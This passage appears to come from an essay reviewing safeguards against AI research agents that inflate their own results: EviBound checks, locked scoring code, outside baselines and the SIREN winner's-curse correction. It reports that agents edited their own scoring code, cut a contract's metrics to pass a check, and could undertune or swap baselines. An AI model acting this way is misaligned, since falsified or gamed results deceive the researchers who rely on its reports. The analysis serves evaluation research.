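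The contrast between none and seven overstates the effect. The version that relied on prompts did not have to record results in MLflow, but Chen's verification accepted only results recorded there. An agent that did the work and saved it elsewhere would have counted as making a false claim. Chen also ran each task only once per version, arguing that a binary outcome needs no repeats, but a language model may log its results on one attempt and not on the next.

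The evidence that both checks are necessary is weaker still. Chen reports that a version with only the second check "hallucinated" on two tasks, but that check rejected both, so no false claim got through. The first check mainly saved time on runs that would have failed anyway. The task it blocked was one that the single-check version had completed and verified. The results tables are inconsistent about whether that version verified five tasks or six.

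The larger problem is that EviBound's checks can miss the three moves. A baseline given only one trial would pass, because its run finishes and produces all the right files. The system can also make metric switching easier. In one task, the agent's contract promised eight metrics, but the first check found that the code did not compute three of them. The agent then cut the contract to five metrics and passed on its next attempt. If a score falls outside the promised range, EviBound sends the agent back to revise the contract. Readers would need to see both the original and final contracts to notice such changes.

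### Locking the scoring code

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested the rule that an agent must not control its own scoring. Their agents had to improve programs for predicting credit risk, recognising images and judging whether film reviews were positive. In some runs, the agents could edit the code that computed their official score. In others, a clean copy of that code outside the workspace computed the score.

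Without being told to cheat, agents edited the scoring code or the way it reported results in half the runs. When those edits took effect, the reported scores tended to exceed the true ones. Scoring with an outside copy of the code prevented the edits from affecting any result. This safeguard did not stop programs that the researchers had written to read the test data during training, which succeeded every time unless a separate rule denied access to the files.

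The finding that half of the runs edited the scoring code is not a reliable estimate for current agents. Atinafu and Cohen used two small, old open models. Each of two agent designs contributed half of the runs, so one design may have edited the code every time and the other never. A more capable agent still cannot edit locked scoring code unless it breaks out of its restrictions. But locking the code does not stop an agent from undertuning the baseline, and the program will then score that baseline accurately and report a false gain.

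### Baselines that the agent does not build

An outside baseline can reveal problems that a locked score misses. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could build one with little computation. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers that had proposed new deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*-family journals. For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and the test inputs, but not the test answers. It wrote one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors and could not use pretrained models. A separate program then graded the predictions. They repeated this five times per task.

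They measured how much of the published method's advantage over a trivial predictor the new baseline recovered:

strength = (automatic baseline − trivial predictor) / (published method − trivial predictor)

A baseline's strength is 0% if it does no better than a trivial predictor, such as one that gives every item the most common label, and 100% if it matches the published method. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The automatic baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting these as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged.

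Suppose that labelling every review genuine scores 60% and a new method scores 90%. A baseline with a strength of 95.5% would score about 88.7%. If the paper's own baseline had scored 80%, replacing it with this stronger one would shrink the reported gain from ten points to about 1.3. Some gain would remain, as it did on the other 24 tasks. The results do not show that the original papers used weak baselines, because Ellington and colleagues compared their programs with the new methods, not with the papers' own baselines.

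Claude had some help from the task documentation, which stated the published score for most tasks, and it may have seen some of the papers or datasets in training. But in a follow-up on nine tasks, withholding the text of the paper lowered the median strength from 88% to about 83%, which was not a statistically significant drop. This suggests that the model was not just following the published method.

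An outside baseline can show that the agent's baseline was too weak, by beating it under the same conditions, but it can't show that the agent's baseline was good. Claude recovered less than half the advantage on six tasks, all of which involved raw sequences, chemical structures or atomic coordinates, so a poor score from an outside model on such data would be little reassurance. Ellington and colleagues tested papers written by people, but the method needs only the data, the metric and the reported score, so it should transfer to agents' papers. If the same model writes both baselines, it may make the same mistake in both.

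### Correcting the winner's score

Even a well-tuned method can have an inflated score if the agent picks its best setting and reports the result on the same test questions. The highest score is partly luck, a problem known as the *winner's curse*. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a correction named SIREN, which works as follows:

1. When tuning ends, freeze the shortlist of candidate settings.
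2. Take questions that the tuning never used and split them at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. Score the candidates on the second half, and average these scores using the weights from the first.
5. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.
6. Randomly reweight each question's contribution 2,000 times to see how far the estimate might vary, which gives a confidence interval.

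A candidate that was lucky on the first half gets more weight, but its luck does not carry over to the second. The weight of candidate k depends on its score s:

weight of k = exp(sₖ / τ) / Σ exp(sᵢ / τ)

The sum covers the whole shortlist, and a smaller τ gives more of the weight to the leader.

The researchers tried this on mathematics and law questions, with 11 language models, two tuning programs and four tuning budgets. The candidates were ways of prompting the model. The researchers compared each reporting method with a reference score computed from many random splits. When the winner was scored on the same questions used to choose it, its score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and tuning program. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference.

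Much of that difference, though, comes from how the reference is calculated rather than from luck. The main experiments used τ = 1 and scores between 0 and 1, which makes the weights almost equal, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average. For example, two candidates that score 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, which gives a reference of about 35%, although anyone choosing between them would use the second. The researchers acknowledge that the differences can reflect both luck and the change in reporting rule, and they assess each rule against its own target in a separate analysis.

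Another of their comparisons gives a better estimate of how much luck raises the winner's score. They picked the best candidate on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half, again over ten splits. Scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points higher when the winner was scored on the same questions used to pick it, in all four combinations of subject and tuning program. The true effect of luck may be slightly smaller, because choosing with half the questions makes a worse choice more likely. But 0.8 points would still matter for gains as small as those in the Min-K%++ paper.

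The correction removes only the effect of luck, so a comparison is still unfair if the methods were tuned unequally. The researchers' method does allow comparisons at equal budgets chosen in advance, which an agent's paper would need.

### What the rules cost

Fair tuning takes more computing. In the fake-review experiment, if each program also needs three final runs with different random seeds, the unequal version takes 27 training runs, while trying twenty settings for each program takes 46. Trying five settings for the baseline would take 31 and still remove most of the false gain under the earlier assumptions. An outside baseline can also be quick to run. On the nine follow-up tasks, a single attempt with a 30-minute limit reached an average strength of 88%, against 96% for five hours of repeated attempts, a difference that could be chance. Locking the scoring code and restricting access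 to the data added about 2% to the running time when the agent changed nothing. When agents edited the code, locking the scoring added 25% to 31%, partly because of extra checks.

A fixed plan can also block a sensible change. The agents whose tree search ran too slowly could have ended up with no result if a rule had barred any departure from the plan. A better rule would let an agent amend the plan if it records the change and the reason before it sees the test scores. If the agent changes the metric, the paper should report both the old and the new one, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with its two tests in the plasma-physics paper.

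Agents can also learn to pass a check without fulfilling its purpose. An agent might train a good baseline to reach the required F1 of 0.79, then use a worse copy in the final comparison. The control program can prevent this by saving the baseline that passed and using it in the final comparison.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research system that tests its checks before relying on them. One agent picks an open problem whose solutions a program can check exactly, then writes that program and at least four test cases. The program must give the correct value for valid solutions, and must reject invalid ones or score them no higher than a known starting solution. Then a fresh agent tries to build invalid solutions that the program accepts. A researcher could test the fake-review checks the same way, by giving them a run with 500 reviews, a run with invented reviews and a run with a swapped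 baseline. But no program can determine exactly whether a range of learning rates gave the baseline a fair chance.

Outsiders can confirm that an agent followed such rules only if its developers release records of its runs. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 research systems had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.
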